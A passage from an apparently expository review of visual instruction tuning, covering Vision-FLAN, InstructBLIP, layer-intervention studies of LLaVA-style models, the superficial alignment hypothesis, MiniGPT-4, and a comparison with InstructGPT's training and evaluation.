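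They started from LLaVA's architecture after the caption stage and tuned the connector and the backbone on this data. Scores on four benchmarks rose as they added tasks. Since more tasks also meant more data, they ran a second experiment in which the total number of examples stayed roughly constant:

| Benchmark | 10 tasks, 10,000 examples each | 187 tasks, 500 each | 20 tasks, 10,000 each | 187 tasks, 1,000 each |
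|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 58.3 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 63.5 |
| MME | 723.9 | 1314.3 | 897.3 | 1373.5 |
| POPE | 81.0 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| MMMU | 32.6 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

MMBench and MMMU are multiple-choice tests, and POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not there. The runs with 187 tasks scored higher in every comparison, even though they used slightly fewer examples. But most of the differences are small, and the only huge one is on MME, which consists of yes-or-no questions. The model trained on ten tasks may therefore have lost many points there by answering in the wrong form. The result could also depend on which ten or twenty tasks the team chose.

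Later work supports this. In *TaskGalaxy* (2025), scores on several benchmarks, including ChartQA and MMMU, rose steadily as the number of task types increased to 19,227. Performance also generally improved when its developers kept all 19,227 types and raised the maximum number of examples per type from 5 to 55, so more examples can help even when the tasks are already varied.

*Personalized Vision via Visual In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that adding training tasks improved its model's performance on new tasks, while adding data mainly helped with tasks seen in training. For a fixed amount of training data, spreading the examples over more tasks worked better than using more examples per task, and the advantage grew with the number of tasks. The model produces images rather than text, and the experiment covered at most 20 tasks, so the result applies to vision-language models only by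 analogy.

Researchers still use Vision-FLAN for controlled experiments. For example, *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) trains 3-billion-parameter models on 136 of the dataset's 187 tasks.

### A thousand examples for style

Vision-FLAN Base, which was trained on all 187 tasks, beat LLaVA-1.5 on MMBench (69.8 to 66.7) and MME. But on LLaVA-Bench, which consists of open-ended requests, it scored 38.5 to LLaVA-1.5's 70.7. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the short answers in the academic datasets, which the model had learned to imitate.

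They then fine-tuned Base on just 1,000 of the examples GPT-4 had written for LLaVA, and its LLaVA-Bench score jumped to 78.3. The score fell when they added more examples, up to the full 158,000. The team concludes that GPT-4's examples hardly add to what the model can do and mainly shift its answers towards a format people prefer.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since further tuning on GPT-4's examples did not improve Base's score on MME. The second half needs a caveat, because GPT-4 grades the answers in LLaVA-Bench and a model trained on GPT-4's writing may have an advantage. A thousand examples were enough to match GPT-4's preferences, but people's preferences were not measured.

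The thousand examples also lowered the model's scores on MMBench, from 69.8 to 67.6, and MME, from 1537.8 to 1490.6. With more examples, the model became biased towards answering "Yes" on POPE, even when the object was not in the image. This may be because GPT-4 wrote the data from lists of objects that were present, so "no" was probably a rare answer. At 1,000 examples the bias had not yet appeared, and the POPE score barely changed (85.9 to 86.1).

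The order of training also matters. When the team mixed the same 1,000 examples in with the 187 tasks, the LLaVA-Bench score was 52.7, and mixing in all 158,000 gave only 63.9. The 1,000 detailed answers determined the model's style when they were placed at the end of training, but in the mixture they were only about 0.06% of 1.66 million mostly terse answers.

Finally, the team tested which parts of the model needed to change. Training only the connector on the 187 tasks raised the MMBench score from 45.0 to 52.4. Training only the backbone raised it to 69.2, almost as much as training both (69.8). The finished model kept more than 90% of its performance on most tests when they put the old connector back. They conclude that visual instruction tuning mainly teaches the backbone to understand image features. However, the scores would be much the same if the backbone had mainly learned how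 to answer, so distinguishing the two explanations requires evidence from inside the network.

### Candidate explanations

The most common explanation, which Huang and colleagues also give, is that the instruction specifies which task to perform. A model that learns this during training can then follow new instructions.

The model failed at grounded VQA when given only the task name but did better with a full instruction, which is good evidence that it uses the instruction's content to do new tasks. *MultiInstruct* also found that tuning on its multimodal tasks raised OFA's score on 20 held-out text-only tasks from 2.25 to 12.18, so the model seems to have learned something about instructions that does not depend on images. This gain is modest compared with tuning directly on text instructions, which gave 43.61.

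Plain task names work on other tasks, which is evidence against the strong version of this explanation. Sanh and colleagues decline to endorse it even for text. They cite experiments that cast doubt on how much prompts work through their meaning, and claim only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks.

Varied tasks may also keep a model from settling on one answer format. A model trained only on captions can ignore its instructions, as in LLaVA's caption stage. If some examples end in a number, some in a letter and some in a paragraph, the model has to use the instruction to choose a format. This would explain the jump on MME with 187 tasks, and would partly explain why OFA improved so much with only task names.

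Training on a narrow set of tasks can damage abilities a model already has. *Vero* (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of instruction tuning to train Qwen2.5-VL on one category of visual tasks at a time. Training on any category other than captioning and instruction following lowered the model's score on captioning and instruction following by 15.8 to 35.5 points. Mixing the categories prevented this drop. This result concerns keeping an ability rather than gaining one, but the cause may be similar.

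Training on varied tasks does not guarantee varied answers, however. Vision-FLAN Base was trained on 187 tasks and still answered too briefly, because most of those tasks had brief answers. To avoid this problem, InstructBLIP's developers added words such as "short" and "briefly" to some of the instructions for datasets with short answers, so that the model would associate short answers with being asked for them.

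A third possibility is that the backbone LLM already knows the tasks from text. If so, a model that can answer questions about a written description only needs access to the picture. InstructBLIP provides the best evidence. Its backbone stayed frozen throughout, so it already had any ability it showed on held-out tasks and only needed suitable vectors as input. Performance also depended on the choice of backbone. Versions with FlanT5, whose text training included many multiple-choice datasets, did better on multiple-choice tests, while versions with Vicuna were generally better at open-ended answers.

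This is compatible with Vision-FLAN's much worse performance when its backbone was frozen, because the two models' connectors are very different. InstructBLIP's connector has 188 million trainable parameters and receives the instruction. Vision-FLAN's is a two-layer network that receives only image features, so the backbone must do any adapting to the user's request.

The ability to follow text instructions is not enough for a model to do new image tasks well. When Xu and colleagues tuned OFA on 832 text-only tasks, its average scores fell on five of the nine held-out image tasks. They suspect that the model had learned to rely on the text and neglect the image. Tuning on text and image tasks together prevented most of this drop.

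The last possible explanation is recombination, in which the model handles a new task by combining skills it learned separately. *Visual Compositional Tuning* (2025) divides visual tasks into ten basic capabilities, such as recognising objects, naming colours and judging spatial relations. Working out how objects of different colours are arranged requires all three. A model that has practised each one may manage the combination without any examples of it.

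If this is right, it should matter a great deal *which* tasks are in the training data, and there is some evidence that it does:

- Bai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Concepts or Skills?*, found that each benchmark benefits mainly from training examples with similar visual concepts or from examples with similar skills. They used this to select training data for each benchmark and beat the best existing selection method by 0.9% on average, and by 1.5% on the benchmarks that depend on skills. These are small gains.
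- *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes models on one perception task and measures the effect on others without further training. Some tasks form clusters that help each other, while other combinations make performance worse.

Adding training tasks may help partly because a set of 187 tasks is more likely than a set of 10 to include one that resembles the test. If models learned only to follow instructions in general, the choice of training tasks would matter much less than it does.

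These explanations are compatible, and a combination of them fits the results best. The backbone supplies much of the knowledge about the task. Tuning teaches the model to connect that knowledge with image features and to choose a suitable form of answer. The instruction's wording matters most when the task calls for an unusual output. Recombination of skills also seems likely, but nobody has shown how far it extends, because that would require tasks whose component skills are all known.

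### How new are the held-out tasks?

All of this depends on the test tasks being new to the model, which is a matter of degree. Sanh and colleagues admit that sorting datasets into tasks is fuzzy. They held out sentence completion partly because it might be too close to natural language inference. FLAN's clusters involve similar judgements.

Visual datasets raise the same problem in several ways. InstructBLIP's developers made sure that no test data appeared in the training sets, but images, skills and forms of question still overlap:

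- **Images.** Flickr30K is a held-out captioning dataset of photographs from Flickr. The photographs in COCO, on which the model trained, also come from Flickr.
- **Skills.** TextVQA, which is held out, asks about writing in images. Two of the training datasets, OCR-VQA and TextCaps, also require the model to read such writing.
- **Questions.** The test prompt for the video datasets is "Question: … Short answer:". The prompt for VizWiz is identical, and VizWiz belongs to a category that was in training.

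The most striking case is video question answering, one of the four task categories that InstructBLIP's developers call entirely unseen. The gains there were large. With FlanT5-XL, for example, the score on the MSRVTT-QA dataset rose from 16.2 to 25.0. This generalization is useful, but the task is less new than "entirely unseen" suggests. The model receives each video as four still frames, so the task is quite close to answering a question about a photograph.

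Gains in the other unseen categories were smaller. Scores on the three visual reasoning datasets rose by about 4.4 points each. The score on HatefulMemes, which asks whether a meme is hateful, rose from 53.0 to 56.6, where guessing gives 50. The Visual Dialog score rose only from 45.7 to 46.6, although the training data included LLaVA's conversations, which should have helped with dialogue. Resemblance to the training data therefore doesn't explain all of these results.

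Vision-FLAN's tests are even harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues evaluate on separate benchmarks but do not hold out whole task types. They report an average score of 87.2 on four basic image classification datasets, including CIFAR-10, compared with 73.3 for LLaVA-1.5. But they also cite CINIC-10, which combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If any of the 187 training tasks use CINIC-10, the model trained on part of the test material.

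A convincing test would hold out every dataset that needs a particular skill, not just one dataset. Wei and colleagues could come close to this in 2021 because they controlled the whole list of instruction tasks. This is much harder with current models. Qwen3-VL, for example, trains on tens of millions of exercises before its instruction tuning, and data on that scale probably covers all but a few visual skills.

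## What does the tuning change inside the model?

Vision-FLAN's scores do not show what its backbone learned. Visual instruction tuning may give a model new abilities, or it may let the model apply abilities that the backbone LLM already has to images. *MetaMorph* (2024), which extends instruction tuning to models that also generate images, favours the second explanation. It suggests that language models may have an innate ability to understand images, which light fine-tuning unlocks.

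The success of visual instruction tuning, which they cite as evidence, doesn't prove their claim, because tuning would also succeed if it taught the model something new. Researchers learn more by changing one part of a model or its training and measuring the effect.

### Blocking the image layer by layer

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) studied seven open models in this way. The two most relevant here are LLaVA-7B, the version of LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter backbone, and OneVision-4B, the smaller version of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.

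A backbone LLM is a stack of layers. LLaVA-7B has 32, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer updates the vectors of all the image patches and word pieces, partly through attention, in which each position collects information from earlier positions. Image content can reach the words of the answer only through attention.

Palacios and colleagues used two interventions:

- **Attention knockout** sets the attention score between text positions and image positions to minus infinity in chosen layers. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, then gives the image a weight of zero. The text can't take anything from the image in those layers, but the image vectors still update one another.
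- **Layer skipping** also stops the processing of the image itself. It copies the image vectors from one layer directly to a later one, so they arrive there unchanged.

The team averaged scores over six benchmarks of questions about images. They set the intact model's score to 1 and the score with the image removed from every layer to 0. Removing the image features from the first six layers preserved more than 90% of performance, so the connector's output can be almost as useful when it enters the backbone at the seventh layer as at the first. Performance fell to chance only after the team skipped about half of the layers.

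They also skipped five layers at a time, which did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA-7B, layer 16 in OneVision-4B and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. Skipping layers at the very beginning or end made little difference.

When the team skipped just a few early layers on text-only tests, however, scores fell to near chance. The team suggests that early layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases, a step that image vectors don't need.

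Comparing the two interventions also helps distinguish the layers where a model processes the image from those where it uses the result. In layers 6 to 12 of OneVision-4B, skipping did great damage but attention knockout did almost none, apparently because the model is still processing the image there and not yet using it to process the text. In LLaVA-7B, image processing and use happen at the same depth.

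These results show where a tuned model uses a picture, but identifying what the tuning changed requires comparing that model with the version before tuning.

### A picture and its caption

For that comparison, Palacios and colleagues wrote each prompt in two forms. One contained an image and a question, and the other contained a caption of the image and the same question. If the backbone represents pictures and descriptions in a similar way, two prompts that are close together in one form should also be close in the other. The team measured this with the information imbalance:

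Δ(image → text) = (2 / N²) · ∑ᵢ rᵢ

N is the number of prompts. For each prompt i, j is the prompt whose vector is closest to i's when both contain images, and rᵢ is j's rank among i's neighbours when all the prompts contain captions instead.

With 1,000 prompts, if each prompt's closest neighbour is the same in both forms, every rank is 1 and Δ is 0.002. If closeness in the image version doesn't predict closeness in the caption version, the average rank is about 500 and Δ is about 1. An average rank of 100 gives a Δ of 0.2. Swapping the two forms gives Δ(text → image), which can differ if one form carries information that the other lacks.

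After instruction tuning, pictures and captions predicted each other well in the middle layers, roughly 6 to 13 in LLaVA-7B and 16 to 22 in OneVision-4B. Captions generally remained more informative than pictures, which is unsurprising given that the backbone had been trained mostly on text.

The middle layers also group pictures by content. In one experiment, the team gave the models ten-option classification questions with shuffled letters, so that "dog" might be A for one picture and C for the next. At layer 12 of LLaVA-7B, about 90% of a picture's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. In later layers this fell below 40%, as pictures with the same correct letter moved together. So the model identifies the dog in the middle layers and prepares the answer "C" in later ones.

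These comparisons all use the vector at the last position of the prompt. In an appendix, Palacios and colleagues instead compare LLaVA-7B's image vectors with its caption vectors, and the results are less consistent. The average imbalance between middle layers fell from 0.47 to 0.33 with tuning, but between late layers it was 0.13 before tuning and 0.14 after.

The second pair of numbers is important, though it appears in an appendix. Before instruction tuning, the backbone was an unmodified Vicuna that had never trained on an image, yet its late layers already arranged pictures much as they arranged captions. This is evidence for the access view, at least for general content. It also shows that where tuning improves modality alignment depends on which vectors one compares.

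In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) found signs that the backbone's own features change too. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's vectors into many features that people can try to interpret. They took autoencoders trained on the text-only model Llama 3.1 and refitted them to a LLaVA-style model with the same backbone. They then looked for features that responded to images and whose direction had rotated strongly.

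About 5% of features met both conditions, though the exact figure means little because the team defined strong rotation as the most-rotated quarter. Some of these features became more active on questions about left and right, above and behind. The team traced their activation to a small number of attention heads (units that each perform their own attention step) in the middle layers. The tuning seems to have adapted some text features to visual uses, rather than only connecting visual input to unchanged features. Some of the rotation may also come from refitting the autoencoders to new data.

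### Tuning a third of the layers

If the middle layers do most of the work, tuning them alone should be nearly enough. Palacios and colleagues tested this by repeating the instruction tuning with most of the backbone frozen. In LLaVA-7B they tuned only layers 6 to 16, and in OneVision-4B only layers 8 to 25. In separate runs they tuned only the *other* layers. The connector trained in every run, as did OneVision-4B's image encoder. The table gives scores as percentages of those from full tuning:

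| Benchmarks | LLaVA-7B, layers 6–16 | LLaVA-7B, other layers | OneVision-4B, layers 8–25 | OneVision-4B, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (12) | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions (4) | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Matching images to captions (2) | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Captioning (2) | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All 20 | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
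| Text-only tests (6) | 99.4 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.1 |

Eleven middle layers of LLaVA-7B did better than the 21 others, which is good evidence that a layer's position matters. Their advantage was larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image. Image dependence is measured here as the share of its score that a model loses without the image. For InternVL2-8B, MMBench drops from 81.7 to 21.0, a loss of 74%, while ScienceQA drops from 97.1 to 74.4, or 23%. Across 18 benchmarks, the correlation between image dependence and the advantage of the middle layers was about 0.5.

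Palacios and colleagues call the middle layers "sufficient" for multimodal integration, and the table supports that. It doesn't show that tuning them is necessary, since tuning everything else in OneVision-4B kept 98.0% of the score. The image still passes through the middle layers, which apparently work without further changes. OneVision-4B's backbone had probably learned much of this integration already, during earlier training on 85 million captioned images.

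The percentages also start from a high floor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs*, tuned different sets of layers in Bunny-Llama-3-8B-V, a model with 32 layers, and averaged the scores on ten visual benchmarks:

| Layers tuned | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 62.2 |
| 8 spread evenly | 61.8 |
| 0–7 | 60.2 |
| 8–15 | 60.5 |
| 16–23 | 59.5 |
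| 24–31 | 57.3 |
| Only layer 31 | 57.1 |

Tuning a single layer kept 92% of the full score, so the 93.7% for LLaVA-7B's outer layers is a weaker result than it seems. Tuning eight evenly spaced layers worked better than tuning any block of eight adjacent layers, including the block in the lower middle. Both studies find that tuning only the top layers works badly, but Wang and colleagues' results don't support the idea that tuning must reach one special region.

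They also undid the tuning in parts of LLaVA by restoring Vicuna's original parameters, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the correct answers better. On questions about text in images, restoring any block of eight layers lowered the perplexity slightly, from 2.43 to between 1.87 and 2.18. Restoring all the layers raised it to 80.75. So LLaVA needs the changes to its backbone, but not those in any one block of eight layers. This fits Vision-FLAN, whose connector hardly changed during instruction tuning. Xu and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between its parameters before and after.

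Palacios and colleagues' text-only results come from six tests of knowledge and common sense. Tuning the middle layers of LLaVA-7B gave almost the same scores as full tuning. Tuning the outer layers lowered scores by 8.3%, with nearly all of the drop on CommonsenseQA, which fell from 60.5 to 41.9, and MMLU, which fell from 41.6 to 35.5. In those runs the team also trained the parameters that turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, which may have contributed. OneVision-4B showed no difference, so the results don't show that tuning the outer layers harms text skills in general. These comparisons are all with full tuning, so they don't measure how much skill a backbone loses when visual tuning begins.

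The choice of benchmarks is the main limit on what the results show about human intent. Most of the 20 benchmarks consist of questions about a picture, scored on a letter or a short answer, and the rest involve captions. A good score requires the model to connect the picture with its stored knowledge, which is modality alignment. The scores barely depend on whether an answer is the length a user asked for or would help anyone.

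When instruction following does affect these scores, Palacios and colleagues treat it as a nuisance. Cambrian-8B, one of the seven models, scored 8.5% on a benchmark of spatial questions with the image and 33.7% without it. They attribute the low score to wrongly formatted answers and exclude it from their measure of image dependence. That's reasonable for a study of visual processing, but someone interested in instruction following would want to know why the model formatted its answers wrongly.

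Indirect evidence about answer formats comes from LLaVA-7B, which kept 98.2% of its multiple-choice score with layers 17 to 31 frozen, even though the answer letter forms in the later layers. Vicuna's late layers could probably produce that letter already, because Vicuna had learned from text to follow instructions.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers who work on text had already proposed a general version of the access view, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training. Alignment, the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, only teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for alignment.

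Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200, and selected 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers were all written in the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples, and they judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues also checked 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

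Training on a thousand examples clearly had a large effect. But most of the prompts asked for advice, explanations or creative writing, where people mostly want a fluent answer in the right style. The experiment provided little evidence about tasks with one correct answer.

### Seven minutes of training

The closest visual case is *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which connected BLIP-2's image encoder and Q-Former to Vicuna through a single linear layer and trained only that layer.

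The first stage used about 5 million captioned images. Afterwards the model could respond sensibly to a picture, but it often repeated itself, stopped mid-sentence or drifted into irrelevant text. Zhu and colleagues then built a small dataset to fix this. They had the model describe 5,000 images in detail, used ChatGPT to clean up the descriptions, and checked the results by hand, keeping about 3,500. The second training stage ran for 400 steps of 12 examples each, which took about seven minutes on one graphics processor.

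To measure the effect, they counted failures on 100 images before and after the second stage:

| Request | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image in detail | 35% | 2% |
| Write a poem about the image | 32% | 1% |

The second row stands out because the 3,500 examples contained descriptions but no poems. Zhu and colleagues explain this result as a combination of two skills. Vicuna could already write poems, and the first stage taught the model to use images. The short, noisy captions used in that stage also distorted the model's language, which the second stage restored.

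This explanation is convincing because the backbone was frozen. The second stage changed only how one linear layer passes images to Vicuna, so it can't have taught Vicuna to write poetry. Human evaluators judged that the tuned model satisfied 65 of 100 requests for recipes, advertisements, poems and explanations of memes, while BLIP-2 satisfied 5. When Zhu and colleagues gave BLIP-2 the same second-stage training, its answers stayed short and it still couldn't explain the memes they tried. They put this down to its weaker backbone, which would have lacked the abilities that the tuning gives access to.

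MiniGPT-4 could write a poem about a picture, but it needed more than access to its existing abilities to answer precise questions about one. On GQA's scene questions, it scored 32.2, compared with BLIP-2's 42.4. Its score rose to 43.5 after Zhu and colleagues trained it further, letting the backbone change slightly and adding examples from three question-answering datasets. They made both changes at once, so the gain could come from either. Vision-FLAN's 1,000 examples similarly changed its style without improving its performance on visual tests.

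### How superficial is it?

Later work on text has challenged the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned several pre-trained models on growing numbers of examples. Performance P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, for example, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. Format errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

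They also trained one model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the first got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the first model's answers 84.4% of the time. A model judge can badly overrate answers written in the style of an assistant, so LIMA's preference results are weak evidence about ability.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge differently, as whatever a model gains when only its output layer changes. This knowledge accounted for most of what alignment training achieved on safety and on avoiding toxic language, but fell short on mathematics and truthfulness.

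Both challenges depend on what "superficial" means, and Zhou and colleagues never defined it precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition. Let θ be a pre-trained model and let T be a task on which one wants a score of at least δ. Then

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches δ on T with access to θ

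The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changed parameters. The revised hypothesis is that this program is short for many difficult tasks.

Some of the programs that adapt the models are very short. Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models got between 2.6% and 29.6% right on grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest model to 72.2%. For following instructions with checkable constraints, every model needed a larger program, a little over a megabyte, to reach its best score.

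This definition makes much of Raghavendra and colleagues' evidence compatible with the hypothesis, because a score can keep rising with more data even if most of the gain is easy to achieve. But it doesn't make the strong version defensible. The best mathematics score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could reach from the pre-trained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was 58.4%. The model scored 82.8% after its developers' own post-training. The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that post-training added a new ability, because there may be shorter or better programs that nobody has found.

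The hypothesis also needs restating for images, because pre-training on text does not expose the backbone to them. The visual version can only be that the backbone already has the concepts and writing skills, and that a little training lets the model apply them to images.

### Interventions and inferences

A model can become good at visual questions with no change to its language backbone, provided that it has enough trained parameters elsewhere. MiniGPT-4's backbone never changed, and neither did that of Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, the largest model that Palacios and colleagues studied. Llama's developers added new attention layers that read the image, and the image training never updated the language model's own parameters. Keeping only the added layers between positions 10 and 65 preserved the model's full performance on visual benchmarks, while keeping only the other added layers preserved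 39.5% of it.

The experiment with Vicuna's original parameters shows that the backbone has to change in LLaVA's design, where the connector is small. It is less certain what the backbone gains from those changes. Naghashyar and colleagues' rotated features suggest new visual skills, such as telling left from right, but most of the evidence compares a model before and after tuning, which doesn't isolate the cause.

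The claims that tuning "unlocks" understanding or teaches only style are still inferences from behaviour, as is any claim about where a model represents what its user wants. The layer experiments measured correct answers to visual questions, and only Zhu and colleagues asked people whether a response satisfied the request. None of these studies blocked or restored part of a model and then checked whether it still kept to a length limit or answered the question the user meant to ask.

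## How does visual instruction tuning compare with the training of InstructGPT?

The layer experiments measured whether answers were correct, not whether users were satisfied. OpenAI's team evaluated InstructGPT mainly by people's preferences and also trained the model on them. Liu and colleagues list InstructGPT among the instruction-tuned language models whose success made it natural to try the same with images. But LLaVA's training follows only the first of InstructGPT's three steps, and it uses answers written by GPT-4 instead of people.

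### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they spotted sensitive content. In the first step, the contractors wrote demonstrations, which are examples of how the model should respond to a prompt, and the team used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 to reproduce them. The contractors also wrote nearly nine in ten of the 12,725 training prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3.

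In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, most of them from the fine-tuned model. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them from customers. It used the rankings to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The loss compares the answers two at a time:

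loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) · E[ ln σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y_w is the answer that the contractor ranked higher, and y_l is the one ranked lower.
- r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and θ stands for the reward model's parameters.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability.
- K is the number of answers ranked, and C(K, 2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs they form. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36.
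- E is the average over the contractors' comparisons.

The value of σ is the estimated probability that a person prefers y_w. If both answers get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the pair contributes 0.69 to the average. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the contribution falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the contribution is 2.13. The average depends only on differences between scores, so the team shifted the scale to give the contractors' demonstrations a mean score of zero.

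The third step is reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts from customers, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads the answers at this stage. Training maximises

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β · ln( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ ln π_RL(z) ]

- φ stands for the parameters of the model in training, and π_RL(y | x) is the probability that this model gives answer y to prompt x.
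- π_SFT(y | x) is the same probability under the supervised model from which this step starts.
- The first E is an average over customer prompts and the model's own answers to them.
- z is a passage of GPT-3's pre-training text, and the second E is an average over such passages.
- β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8 set the weight of the second and third terms.

The term with β penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. This is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement. Given enough freedom, reinforcement learning will find answers that score well but that no contractor would like. The penalty per token is small, but it adds up over a long answer. If each of 100 tokens has become twice as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × ln 2, or about 1.39. That would reduce a reward of 1.5 to a net value of 0.11.

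The term with γ continues to train the model to predict ordinary text. Without it, InstructGPT performed worse than GPT-3 on several public datasets, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a drop in performance an "alignment tax". Adding the pre-training text reduced the drop on all of these datasets, and worked better than a stronger drift penalty.

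### What people preferred

The contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons (95% confidence interval).

GPT-3 does better with a few solved examples in its prompt, so the InstructGPT team also compared their model with GPT-3 prompted this way. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best examples, and the team used the set that gave GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's outputs 71 ± 4% of the time. They also preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

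InstructGPT improved at all three levels of adherence described earlier. It more often attempted the right task and met explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It remained unreliable when a prompt contained several constraints or required a summary with an exact number of sentences.

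A model trained on 40 people's judgements might please only those 40 people. Ouyang and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They hired a second group of contractors who produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.
- They split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of people in their own training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6 ± 0.9%.

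The second result is better than it may look, because contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and a reward model can't do much better than that when the people it predicts disagree. Both tests show that InstructGPT learned more than the quirks of individuals, but they are weak evidence about the general public because the new contractors came from the same vendors as the old ones.

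### A million examples that customers did not want

Models tuned on FLAN and T0 data did well on held-out tasks, so InstructGPT might not have needed new demonstrations. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and had contractors judge the results on customers' prompts.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" compared every model with the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had gone through only the first step of InstructGPT's training. A model of equal quality would win half of the comparisons.

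| GPT-3 after training on | Wins against the model from step one |
|---|---|
| T0 data | 26.8 ± 2% |
| FLAN data | 29.8 ± 2% |
| All three InstructGPT steps | 73.4 ± 2% |

In direct comparisons, InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. On average ratings, the FLAN and T0 models did about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. The paper's introduction calls them "slightly worse" than the model from step one, but this understates the gap, because they lost to that model most of the time despite training on about 70 times as many distinct examples.

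Training the FLAN version on more of the same data would probably not have helped, since its reward model scores stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. The team also used the reward model to pick the best checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) from each run, which, if anything, should have favoured FLAN and T0.

Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, dataset builders favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard for public datasets to match the variety of real requests, even within a single kind of task.

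Short answers may also be part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it, because the contractors' demonstrations were short too. Half of those for prompts the contractors had written themselves were 18 tokens or fewer.

The comparison favours InstructGPT because its training prompts and the test prompts came from the same kind of customer, and the contractors who judged the answers had also supplied its training data. The three models might well rank differently on FLAN's own held-out datasets. That is a reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it also supports the main point that doing well on public datasets and serving users need different training data. The alignment tax is further evidence of this difference, since InstructGPT pleased customers more but did worse on some datasets.

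Vision-FLAN looks like a visual version of this result. Its Base model led on MMBench but scored far below LLaVA on open-ended requests. On MM-Vet, which also tests free-form answers, Xu and colleagues report that Base scored 33.4, rising to 38.0 after training on a thousand of GPT-4's examples. The parallel is incomplete because no users judged the answers, and a gap between two benchmarks is weaker evidence of how well a model serves users than a gap between a benchmark and people's choices.

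### What LLaVA copies

| | InstructGPT | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use images | Not needed | 595,000 captioned images |
| Source of prompts with example answers | Contractors, some customers | GPT-4 |
| Source of example answers | Contractors | GPT-4 |
| Ranked answers | About 33,000 prompts | None |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 customer prompts | None |
| Main judge of the result | Contractors | GPT-4 |

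LLaVA's caption stage has no counterpart in InstructGPT because GPT-3 could already process text. LLaVA's 158,000 instruction examples correspond to InstructGPT's demonstrations, and the original LLaVA had no later training stage.

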